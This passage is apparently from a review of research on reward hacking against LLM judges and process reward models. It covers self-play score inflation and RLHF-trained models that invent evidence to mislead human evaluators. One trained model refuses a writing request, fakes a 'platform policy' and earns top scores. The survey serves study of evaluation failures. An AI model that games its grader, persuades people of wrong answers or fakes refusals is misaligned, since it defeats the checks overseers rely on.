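To reduce false acceptances, Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on pairs of next steps, one correct and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. The training rewards it for scoring the correct step higher, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does for whole responses. The researchers got about 26,000 pairs from existing labels, then expanded the set to roughly 220,000 by also using later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations, since a step that comes too early doesn't follow from what precedes it.

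The false-acceptance rate on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, and the overall balance between the two kinds of error also improved. However, many of the added "wrong" steps are true statements in the wrong place, so a model trained on them may learn to penalise a solution that legitimately skips ahead.

### Changes in wording, order and length

Process reward models' scores seem to depend little on wording. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase solutions, make them wordier or terser, or reorder the text within a step, then checked that the mathematics was unchanged. The average score changed by at most 0.04 for both models they tested.

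The models responded much less consistently to damaged logic. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM cut the score of some solutions by the full point and left many others nearly unchanged. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM's scores generally changed less. An unfounded assumption doesn't always spoil a solution, so some of the unchanged scores may be justified. The paper's plots and table of averages are also inconsistent about how much each model's scores changed when solutions were paired with the wrong question, so the unevenness is the more dependable finding.

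In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found that scores are less stable when the steps themselves change. They tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. They had planted a smooth-looking error in the middle of about half of the original solutions. Even before any further changes, the correlation between score and correctness was only 0.10 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect.

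The researchers then made three kinds of change that were meant to preserve the answer and the logic. They added redundant steps, moved steps around where the logic allowed it, or inserted confident expressions such as "clearly". Different models had different weaknesses:

- Reordering hurt Math-Shepherd most. Its correlation with correctness fell from 0.381 to 0.229, and 33% of the solutions gained more than a tenth in score.
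- Redundant steps had the largest effect on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Its correlation fell from 0.434 to 0.345, and 48% of the solutions gained more than a tenth.
- Confident expressions did little to any model's correlation, which fell by 0.02 at most, though they raised up to 14% of one model's scores by more than a tenth.

This is compatible with the stability Tiwari and colleagues observed, because their edits changed the text inside steps but not the number or order of steps. However, some of the damage from reordering may be genuine. Human annotators reviewed 500 of the altered solutions and found that the reasoning no longer held up in 11.3% of the reordered ones. The researchers removed these cases, but others may remain among the unreviewed solutions.

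Llama 3-8B, an ordinary language model prompted to judge correctness, was steadier. Its correlation started at 0.340 and never fell by more than 0.014. Shihab and colleagues tested three simple defences, and the most balanced was to take the lower of Llama's and Math-Shepherd's scores. This combination scored 0.72 at telling altered solutions from originals, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

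### Training on step scores

Some weaknesses in a grader rarely matter when it scores ordinary solutions but matter more when a model is trained to raise those scores. In two runs, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs failed in different ways.

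With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of its 30 problems. The model being trained was small and could solve almost none of the problems at the start. The run is therefore good evidence that the reward can rise without any real progress, but weaker evidence about whether such training would damage a capable model.

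To see what the grader was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had averaged 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. Rephrasing had a much smaller effect on ordinary solutions, which suggests that the model had learned wording the grader overvalued. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for it to have come mainly from correct solutions.

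With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as grader, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. The result differs from Skywork's because the two models score solutions differently. The Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the researchers used its score for the last step. The Qwen model checks each step for errors, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. A response with no mathematics has no bad step, and the trained model ended up giving the same empty opening sentence to every problem.

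An earlier study, *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), reports a milder form of this in problems with images. Models trained on process rewards became brief and cautious. They went through the given conditions thoroughly and then drew the wrong conclusion. These responses would have earned no reward if graded against an answer key.

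## Training a model against its own judge

Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on the scores of a separate grader. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), C. Zhou instead had language models train on their own verdicts, an arrangement known as self-play. (This is a different Zhou from the one whose team tested hedged answers.)

### The training loop

The main runs used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and math problems from GSM8K. Each run had two rounds, with these steps:

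1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model judges every answer without an answer key and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. When the judge has accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two form a training pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs, then makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.
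4. Zhou compares the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions with a hidden answer key. The judge never sees the key, and the results play no part in training.

Zhou's prompt instructed the judge to be strict, solve the problem independently and score the correctness of the final answer. A separate score covered the reasoning, so the judge had no instruction to reward a good argument.

Over three runs with different random seeds, the share of the model's arithmetic answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% on average. The share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

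Zhou also ran the loop with a reward for matching the answer key. The inflation did not appear, so the judge's verdicts must have caused it, not DPO itself. But accuracy did not improve in such short training even with this perfect grader, so the flat accuracy in the main runs is poor evidence that the judge kept the model from learning.

### What the gap consists of

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy depends on both kinds of grading error. Let a be the model's accuracy, FA the judge's false-acceptance rate and FR its false-rejection rate. The judge passes the correct answers it doesn't reject, plus the wrong answers it accepts:

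pass rate = a(1 − FR) + (1 − a)FA

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)FA − a × FR

Zhou's results on a smaller set of 128 test questions show that nearly all of the gap came from false acceptance. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 29.9%, and its judge accepted about 89% of the wrong answers. The first term is 0.701 × 0.89, or 0.624. The actual gap was 0.61, so the second term is about 0.014, which means the judge rejected only about 5% of the correct answers.

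The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because a judge can't pass more than 100% of the answers. It reaches that limit when the judge accepts everything. Zhou repeated the loop with models of four sizes, each judging itself, and most of them came close:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before → after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% → 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
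| 4 billion | 30.5% → 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
| 8 billion | 32.0% → 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| 14 billion | 42.2% → 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

The 14-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap, but mainly because it got more answers right. As a share of the largest possible gap, its gap was no smaller than the 4-billion-parameter model's.

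A smaller gap of the same kind exists without any training. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges grade answers from three other models. Every judge marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 points on average. The excess was 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, which is fairly easy for such models, and 11 to 22 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions.

### How much depends on the low accuracy

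An accuracy of 20% on GSM8K is unusually low for a Qwen3 model. Zhou's answer format caused it by requiring a short structured response with the model's normal reasoning switched off. With room to reason, the same model solves about 93% of the problems, so the gap could be at most 7 points.

Zhou replies that the danger lies at the edge of a model's ability, where accuracy is low anyway. That is reasonable, and switching off the reasoning is a simple way to reproduce that low accuracy on easy problems. But the result is an odd pairing of a model that usually fails and a judge that could solve almost every problem itself. On problems that are hard for both, the judge would be less likely to catch errors, and any remedy that relies on the judge's own ability would work less well than it does here.

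The inflation does not always happen. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3-12B as both model and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-acceptance rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, neither rate rose. The inflated runs produced longer answers, and the share that hit the length limit grew from 14% to at least 40%. A developer without an answer key could watch for this lengthening, although answers can also get longer when training doesn't cause inflation.

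### Other judges accept the same wrong answers

A different judge, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, still accepted 77% of the errors, which suggests that the trained model had learned more than the quirks of its own judge. Training a Qwen model on a Llama judge's verdicts instead of its own left an average gap of 40 points, much smaller than in the main runs but still large.

Zhou then combined a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. After self-play, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the first run and an average of 65% over three runs. In the first run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two hardly helped.

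Correlated errors explain only part of this. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, because each judge accepted so many of them. The larger problem is that self-play raised all three acceptance rates together. The whole panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers after training, including 117 that no judge had accepted before.

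Zhou explains this with a simple model. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. If three judges each independently accept a moderately plausible error 60% of the time, all three will accept it 22% of the time. For a more plausible error that each accepts 95% of the time, that figure rises to 86%. Training keeps making the answers more plausible, so the panel's acceptance rate increases with its members'. A majority vote has the same weakness, as does any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection.

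Using the panel as the reward during training raised its false-acceptance rate from 41% to 73% and did not change accuracy. The share of wrong answers accepted by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was not used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Panels also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests when nobody is training against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

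k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

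Some of these items are ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, so a shared "error" is sometimes a defensible reading. But difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Other tasks give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and choosing judges from different families did not remove the shared errors. Yue and Vance (2026) tested four judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* and found that when one rejected a right answer, at least two of the others usually did too.

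### Selecting the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection puts similar pressure on a grader without any training. Zhou tested it on 120 recent programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, this time with its full reasoning, and hidden tests determined which programs worked.

With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true rate. When the same model picked one of 16 programs for each problem, the gap grew to 59 points. Nearly 90% of the selected programs passed the judge, but only 29% worked, compared with 27% of random programs. The low accuracy arose naturally here, so these results are better evidence than the GSM8K runs that the gap isn't caused by the answer format.

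The effect depends heavily on how lenient the prompt makes the judge. Under a strict instruction, a Llama judge rejected so many programs that its pass rate for the selected ones was 11 points below the true rate. Under a more lenient instruction, its pass rate for the same programs was 72 points above the true rate. Neither instruction makes the judge a useful grader. When Zhou tested it on single programs, it accepted 10% of the working programs and none of the broken ones under the strict instruction, and 97% of the working programs and 92% of the broken ones under the lenient one.

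False acceptances do more damage when few answers are correct, as Agrawal and colleagues' formula implies. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that keep sampling until one answer passes. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, 9% of those that pass are wrong, but if only 1% are correct, that share rises to 91%. A success after many failures should therefore raise suspicion, because the failures suggest that the problem is too hard for the model. When human experts checked answers that had passed, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts needed.

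Judges can select poorly even when nothing pushes them toward wrong answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing its highest-scored response captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help with choosing among responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave two responses the same score 67% of the time. In a test with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

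### Making the judge answer first

One remedy is to have the judge solve the problem before grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that this often failed when the judge could already see the answers, because it repeated their mistakes in its own working. The fix was to generate the judge's solution separately and then show it to the judge as a reference. The judge still gave the verdict, which could in principle contradict its own solution.

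Zhou compared methods that differ in how firmly they tie the verdict to the judge's own answer. A recompute prompt tells the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the submitted answer if it is uncertain. In commit-first grading, the judge must write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before making any comparison, and the submitted answer passes only if the two match. In blind solving, the judge solves the problem without seeing the submitted answer, and the two are compared afterwards.

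The table gives the rates for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge on answers from the trained model. The blind-solving figure comes from the full test set and the others from the 128-question set.

| Grading method | Can the judge see the answer while solving? | What decides the verdict | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | Yes | The judge's score | About 89% |
| Recompute prompt | Yes | The judge's score | 71.9% |
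| Commit-first | Yes | Match with the judge's answer | 1.2% |
| Blind solving | No | Match with the judge's answer | 1.0% |

The 128 questions yielded roughly 90 wrong answers, so the commit-first rate of 1.2% is about one accepted error. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference from 71.9% is far too large to be chance. The judge's written answers were correct 97% of the time. With Llama 3.1-8B as the judge, commit-first grading accepted an average of 3.5% of the wrong answers over three runs.

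Zhou concludes that commitment is what matters, since commit-first grading works even when the judge can see the answer. Two other differences may contribute. Commit-first grading also replaces the judge's score with a simple match, so the judge can't accept an answer that differs from its own. The judge may also have been allowed a longer output. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens (word fragments), while the blind solver in the Gemma runs needed up to 2,048 to solve the problems. Testing a recompute judge with the same output limit as the commit-first judge and a compulsory match would show how much the written commitment contributes by itself.

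Blind solving also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the Qwen loop using the blind solver's verdict instead of the ordinary judge's, and the blind solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. With the ordinary judge as the reward, false acceptance rose from 65% to 89% on the same questions. Accuracy stayed flat, as it had with the answer key.

In the Gemma experiment, a Qwen blind solver kept the pass rate almost equal to the accuracy in all three runs that used it. Only two of these runs show that blind solving prevented inflation, because the third had the same seed as a run that never inflated under the ordinary judge. The change of judge from Gemma to Qwen doesn't explain the result, because the same Qwen model accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from the two inflated runs when it judged them in the ordinary way, and at most 1% when it solved the problems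 blind.

### Why the judge's own error rate sets the limit

When the verdict is a match, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge has arrived at the same wrong answer. Every false acceptance therefore requires a mistake by the judge. If e is the share of all questions that the judge gets wrong, the share of questions with a wrong answer that passes can't be larger:

(1 − a)FA ≤ e

The left side is the first term of the gap formula, and the second term can only reduce the gap, so the gap can't exceed e either. This holds however persuasive the rationale is, because the match doesn't depend on the rationale. If the judge solves 93% of the problems, the gap is at most 7 points.

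Nothing so far requires independence, provided that e is the error rate of the answers the judge commits to. Independence matters in three places.

Seeing the answer while solving may sway the judge, which may make e higher than when the judge works alone. Blind solving rules this out. It can still happen with commit-first grading, although the judge's 97% accuracy suggests that it rarely did in Zhou's test.

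The false-acceptance rate is a different matter from the gap. Dividing the inequality by 1 − a gives

FA ≤ e / (1 − a)

If e is 7% and the model's accuracy is 20%, FA is at most about 9%. If the model's accuracy is 90%, FA could be as high as 70%, which would happen if the model and the judge fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. Zhou states the limit more simply, as FA ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy, which is correct when that accuracy is measured on the questions the model got wrong. A developer who uses the judge's accuracy on all questions has to assume that the ones the model got wrong are no harder for the judge than the rest.

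Finally, when the answers are numbers, the actual rate is usually far below the limit if the judge and the model make unrelated mistakes, because they seldom give the same wrong number. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the actual rate equals the limit. Training could also raise the actual rate toward the limit, because rewarding a model for matching the judge can teach it the judge's errors.

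The limit can also show whether a judge relies on its own answer. A judge that solved the problems at its usual accuracy and accepted only matching answers would accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. Zhou's recompute judge was told to solve the problem independently, but it accepted 71.9% of them, so it clearly was not following that instruction.

### Solve-first prompts in JUPE

The same test applies to the multimodal judges that Cai and colleagues studied. The judges answered 93.2% of the questions in JUPE's easy set correctly, so if they had accepted only answers matching their own, they would have accepted at most 6.8% of the wrong answers. They actually accepted 16% of wrong answers that came without a rationale and 23% of those that came with a persuasive one.

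Telling judges to determine their own answer first barely helped on the main set. One reason is that the judges had no chance to write that answer down. Another may be that the limit on false acceptances was too high to guarantee an improvement. The judges answered only about 52% of these questions correctly, so e was about 48%, and 53% of the candidate answers were wrong. The highest possible false-acceptance rate was therefore 0.48 / 0.53, or about 90%, which is higher than the judges' rate with no remedy.

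Actual commit-first grading might still do much better than that, since the judges' wrong answers would often differ from the candidates'. But it would also reject a correct answer whenever the judge was wrong. With judges that miss nearly half the questions, false rejections could become the bigger problem.

Lin and colleagues found a similar dependence on the judge's knowledge when they gave judges their own earlier answers as references. Under ordinary grading, how well a judge answered questions was only weakly related to how well it graded answers to them. When judges had their own answers as references, the correlation rose by an average of 0.35. With this method, a developer can choose a judge by testing how well it answers the questions, but a judge that answers badly will also grade badly.

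### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Zhou tested a weak judge on programming problems. Because programs can't be matched exactly, the judge committed to a sketch of its own algorithm before grading the candidates. In a control, it had to write a complete program instead. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, after each judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16.

| Qwen3 judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first | Commit-first with a complete program |
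|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4 billion | Not given | 30.8 | Not given |
| 8 billion | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| 14 billion | Not given | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Committing first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It helped the 8-billion-parameter judge, but a gap of almost 23 points remained. That gap represents hard problems more realistically than the near-zero rates on GSM8K. Zhou writes that committing helps every judge above the smallest size, though only the 8-billion-parameter judge has figures for both methods.

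An independent test found both outcomes with a single judge. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python functions and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. In each of twelve rounds, the search kept the two best of eight candidates as the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from the judge and half from tests visible to the search. Gozel then counted the candidates that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

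| Task and run | Ordinary judging | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals, first run | 90 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Merging intervals, second run | 93 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations, first run | 37 of 96 | 50 of 96 |
| Parsing durations, second run | 41 of 96 | 75 of 96 |

The first task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. The winning function also merged intervals with a gap between them, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The ordinary judge correctly described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. The judge made the same mistake about the task as the function's author, so reading the code more carefully would not have helped.

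On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations. One of the two commit-first runs ended with candidates that passed two thirds of the hidden tests, the same as the judge's own solution, while the search's score was 0.99. The other run mostly recovered, to 95.8%. The first result is what one would expect from the limit if a search learns the judge's mistakes, but it happened in only one of the two runs.

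Gozel suggests testing in advance whether a judge can solve the task. Opus got the durations task wrong in all three attempts and the intervals task wrong in two of three. The perfect commit-first results on intervals may therefore have involved some luck, because the method worked only if the judge happened to commit to a correct solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the intervals task in all three attempts, and under ordinary judging it let through only 4 faulty candidates. A judge's size or price is evidently a poor guide to how well it will grade a particular task.

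The study covers four small tasks, two of which were too easy to produce any gap. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated graders, and so has an interest in finding fault with existing tools, but the test results are public and others can recompute them.

Few developers seem to use the method so far. Gozel examined the default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 where a committed answer would make sense, but none required one. Nine had the judge work through the problem step by step with the answer already in view, much like Zhou's recompute prompt. All nine come from a single template, and a shared typing error shows how developers copied it from one framework to the next.

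Commit-first grading also needs answers that a program can compare. Zhou's near-zero rates come from math problems whose correct solutions always give the same number. Two good essays or pieces of medical advice can differ in almost every sentence, so a judge that required a match would reject most of them. Zhou proposes that the judge could commit to a marking scheme or executable tests instead, but has not tried this on open-ended answers. Developers grading such answers may need another source of criticism, such as the opposing model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

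## What a trained model takes over from its grader

In Zhou's self-play runs, the model learned something that made its judge accept more wrong answers to new questions as well. Three other training experiments show more of what a model learns from its grader. Between them, they used people, a stronger LLM judge and an answer key to check the trained models.

### Persuading people who were not the grader

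The oldest of these experiments concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that stands in for people's judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks and then paid people to check the results. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average).

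The training rewards did not measure correctness directly. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' responses. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing only the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

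The evaluators did not know whether a response came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes and the passage for each reading question, and ten minutes for each program. They were paid more for correct verdicts. Training raised their approval of the model's responses by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
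|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance, although they used their full three minutes.

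According to their comments, the untrained model invented evidence that was often irrelevant or absurd. After training, it invented convincing statistics and picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. It also stopped contradicting itself, whereas earlier it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programs it wrote after training were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. Some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the official ones.

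When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less. The persuasion therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), suggests why persuasion earned such high rewards. It found that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could score little except how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

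They then gave the full passage to both the model and its grader, switched to the newer Llama 3.1-8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They don't count that run as reward hacking, because they define hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. But Wen and colleagues were concerned with approval that rises while accuracy stays flat, and ruling that out for this run would require a new human study.

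Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, but their paper did not mention the cuts and presented the setup as standard RLHF. The evaluators' verdicts are still evidence that a model can learn persuasion from a reward model and use it on people who had no part in the training. It is much less clear how often this happens when the grader can see the evidence.

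### Judges that reason and a "gold" judge

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on everyday requests that have no answer key, such as essays. In place of a key, they used a "gold" judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then trained three other models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on the smaller judges' scores.

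Some of the small judges learned to output only a score. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its scores. The table shows the judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and what happened when other models trained on their scores.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the trained models |
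|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| No reasoning, 14B, with a marking scheme for each request | 89.7 | Fell in the end |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rose to very high levels |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rose to very high levels |
| Reasoning, 4B, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Fell in the end |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Fell in the end |
| Reasoning, 8B, brief (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Fell in the end |
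| Reasoning, 8B, medium (200 tokens on average) | 86.0 | Better than with brief reasoning, but below full reasoning |

Every judge without reasoning was hackable, whatever its size. Most models trained on these judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, while their scores from the gold judge dropped. A larger judge delayed the drop but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters also failed, though less badly.

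Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses poorly predicted these outcomes. The 14-billion-parameter judge with a marking scheme agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet only training with the reasoning judge produced models that the gold judge scored highly. A developer who chose between the two by their benchmark results would have picked the wrong one, if the gold judge's scores were a fair measure of quality.

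One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama model trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then printed a false marker for the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge treated the policy as genuine and gave the response a 9. The researchers inspected 100 responses from this model, and all of them used the same strategy.

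The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, and adding rules aimed at this one did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is a default judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a fixed rival. On Arena-Hard's creative writing requests, the refusing model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama model, trained on a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. This second model rewrote the user's request to include extra requirements that its response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

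Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective by the gold judge's standard, provided they learn from its reasoning. The results could also mean that the small judges inherited the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so a trick that worked on them worked on it too. A judge that learned only the scores would have had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could have caught answers that exploited them. Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, but it would explain why judges with and without the imitation stage gave different results. On either explanation, a high score from a stronger judge is weak evidence of quality when the judge used in training learned from that stronger judge.

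### Wrong answers stay put, but doubts spread

Yue and Vance could measure correctness directly, because they used trivia questions with known answers. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B to answer in a few words or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

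Each run trained a model on 750 questions and used a separate set to test what carried over. When a judge accepted wrong answers, the model learned to repeat them, but almost only on the same questions. The judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

To see whether this was memorisation, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a code computed from the question and answer, so that a model could not learn a rule to predict which ones. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. In other runs, wrong answers that the judge accepted became much more common when questions were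 repeated, while extra training steps without extra repeats made little difference. Learning which wrong answer is rewarded on one question doesn't help the model with other questions, so it can only memorise that answer.

A judge's uncertainty about a whole kind of question had a much wider effect on the trained model. Llama could name 187 of the capitals of former states on a test list, including those of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with a strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" when asked for 98% of them, although none had appeared in training. It still gave an answer for 99% of the capitals of present-day states.

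Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for a former state's capital. Llama had answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge rated "Rome" 96% likely to be correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the researchers had set it to accept only answers it rated above 98%. At its normal setting, it accepted so many wrong answers that the trained models hardly learned to abstain.

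Yue and Vance tested how much those 12 verdicts mattered by copying another judge's rejections and changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen questions on former-state capitals when the grader rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all of them. In a more lenient version, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key would, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

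The reward for abstaining may explain why four rejections were enough. If the grader accepts only eight of the 12 correct answers and almost none of the wrong ones, answering all 17 questions earns an average of about 8/17, or 0.47, per question, slightly less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". A model that treats former states as a group therefore does better by refusing them all. This could also explain why trained models distinguish between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges do. The strict Qwen judge would have accepted 13% of Llama's correct answers about former states, but the model refused nearly all of those too. The judge would also have rejected 14% of the correct answers about present-day states, while the model refused about 1%.

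Llama could still name the capitals it had refused to give, getting 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem, because graders that were equally strict but rejected answers at random led to about as many refusals, only spread differently. Yue and Vance therefore recommend grading the model's most consistent answers before training and counting the judge's rejections for each kind of question.

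The grader's correct verdicts on single answers carried over to the trained model no better than its wrong ones. Even a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, improved the model's answers to new questions by only about one in a hundred compared with a grader that had no knowledge of its own.

### Rewarding the majority answer

That grader works without a judge or an existing answer key. Before training, the researchers sample 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agree, that answer becomes the key for the question. Otherwise, the grader rewards only "I don't know". Training then teaches the model to do in one attempt what it could already do by sampling 32 answers and taking a vote.

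On a scale where 100 means every answer is right and "I don't know" counts as 50, this reward came within 0.2 points of the real answer key on average (95% interval: 1.1 points below to 0.7 above). The trained models refused to give 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they knew, compared with 82% and 98% under the strict Qwen judge.

The method relies on agreement between samples as a sign of correctness, so it also rewards any mistake the model makes consistently. It worked in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but Qwen on TriviaQA ended 3.4 points below the answer key. In that case, answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time, so the reward taught the model to give answers it should have withheld. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but a developer would need some labelled questions to find the right threshold, so the method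 is not entirely label-free.

### Why the experiments disagree about how far mistakes spread

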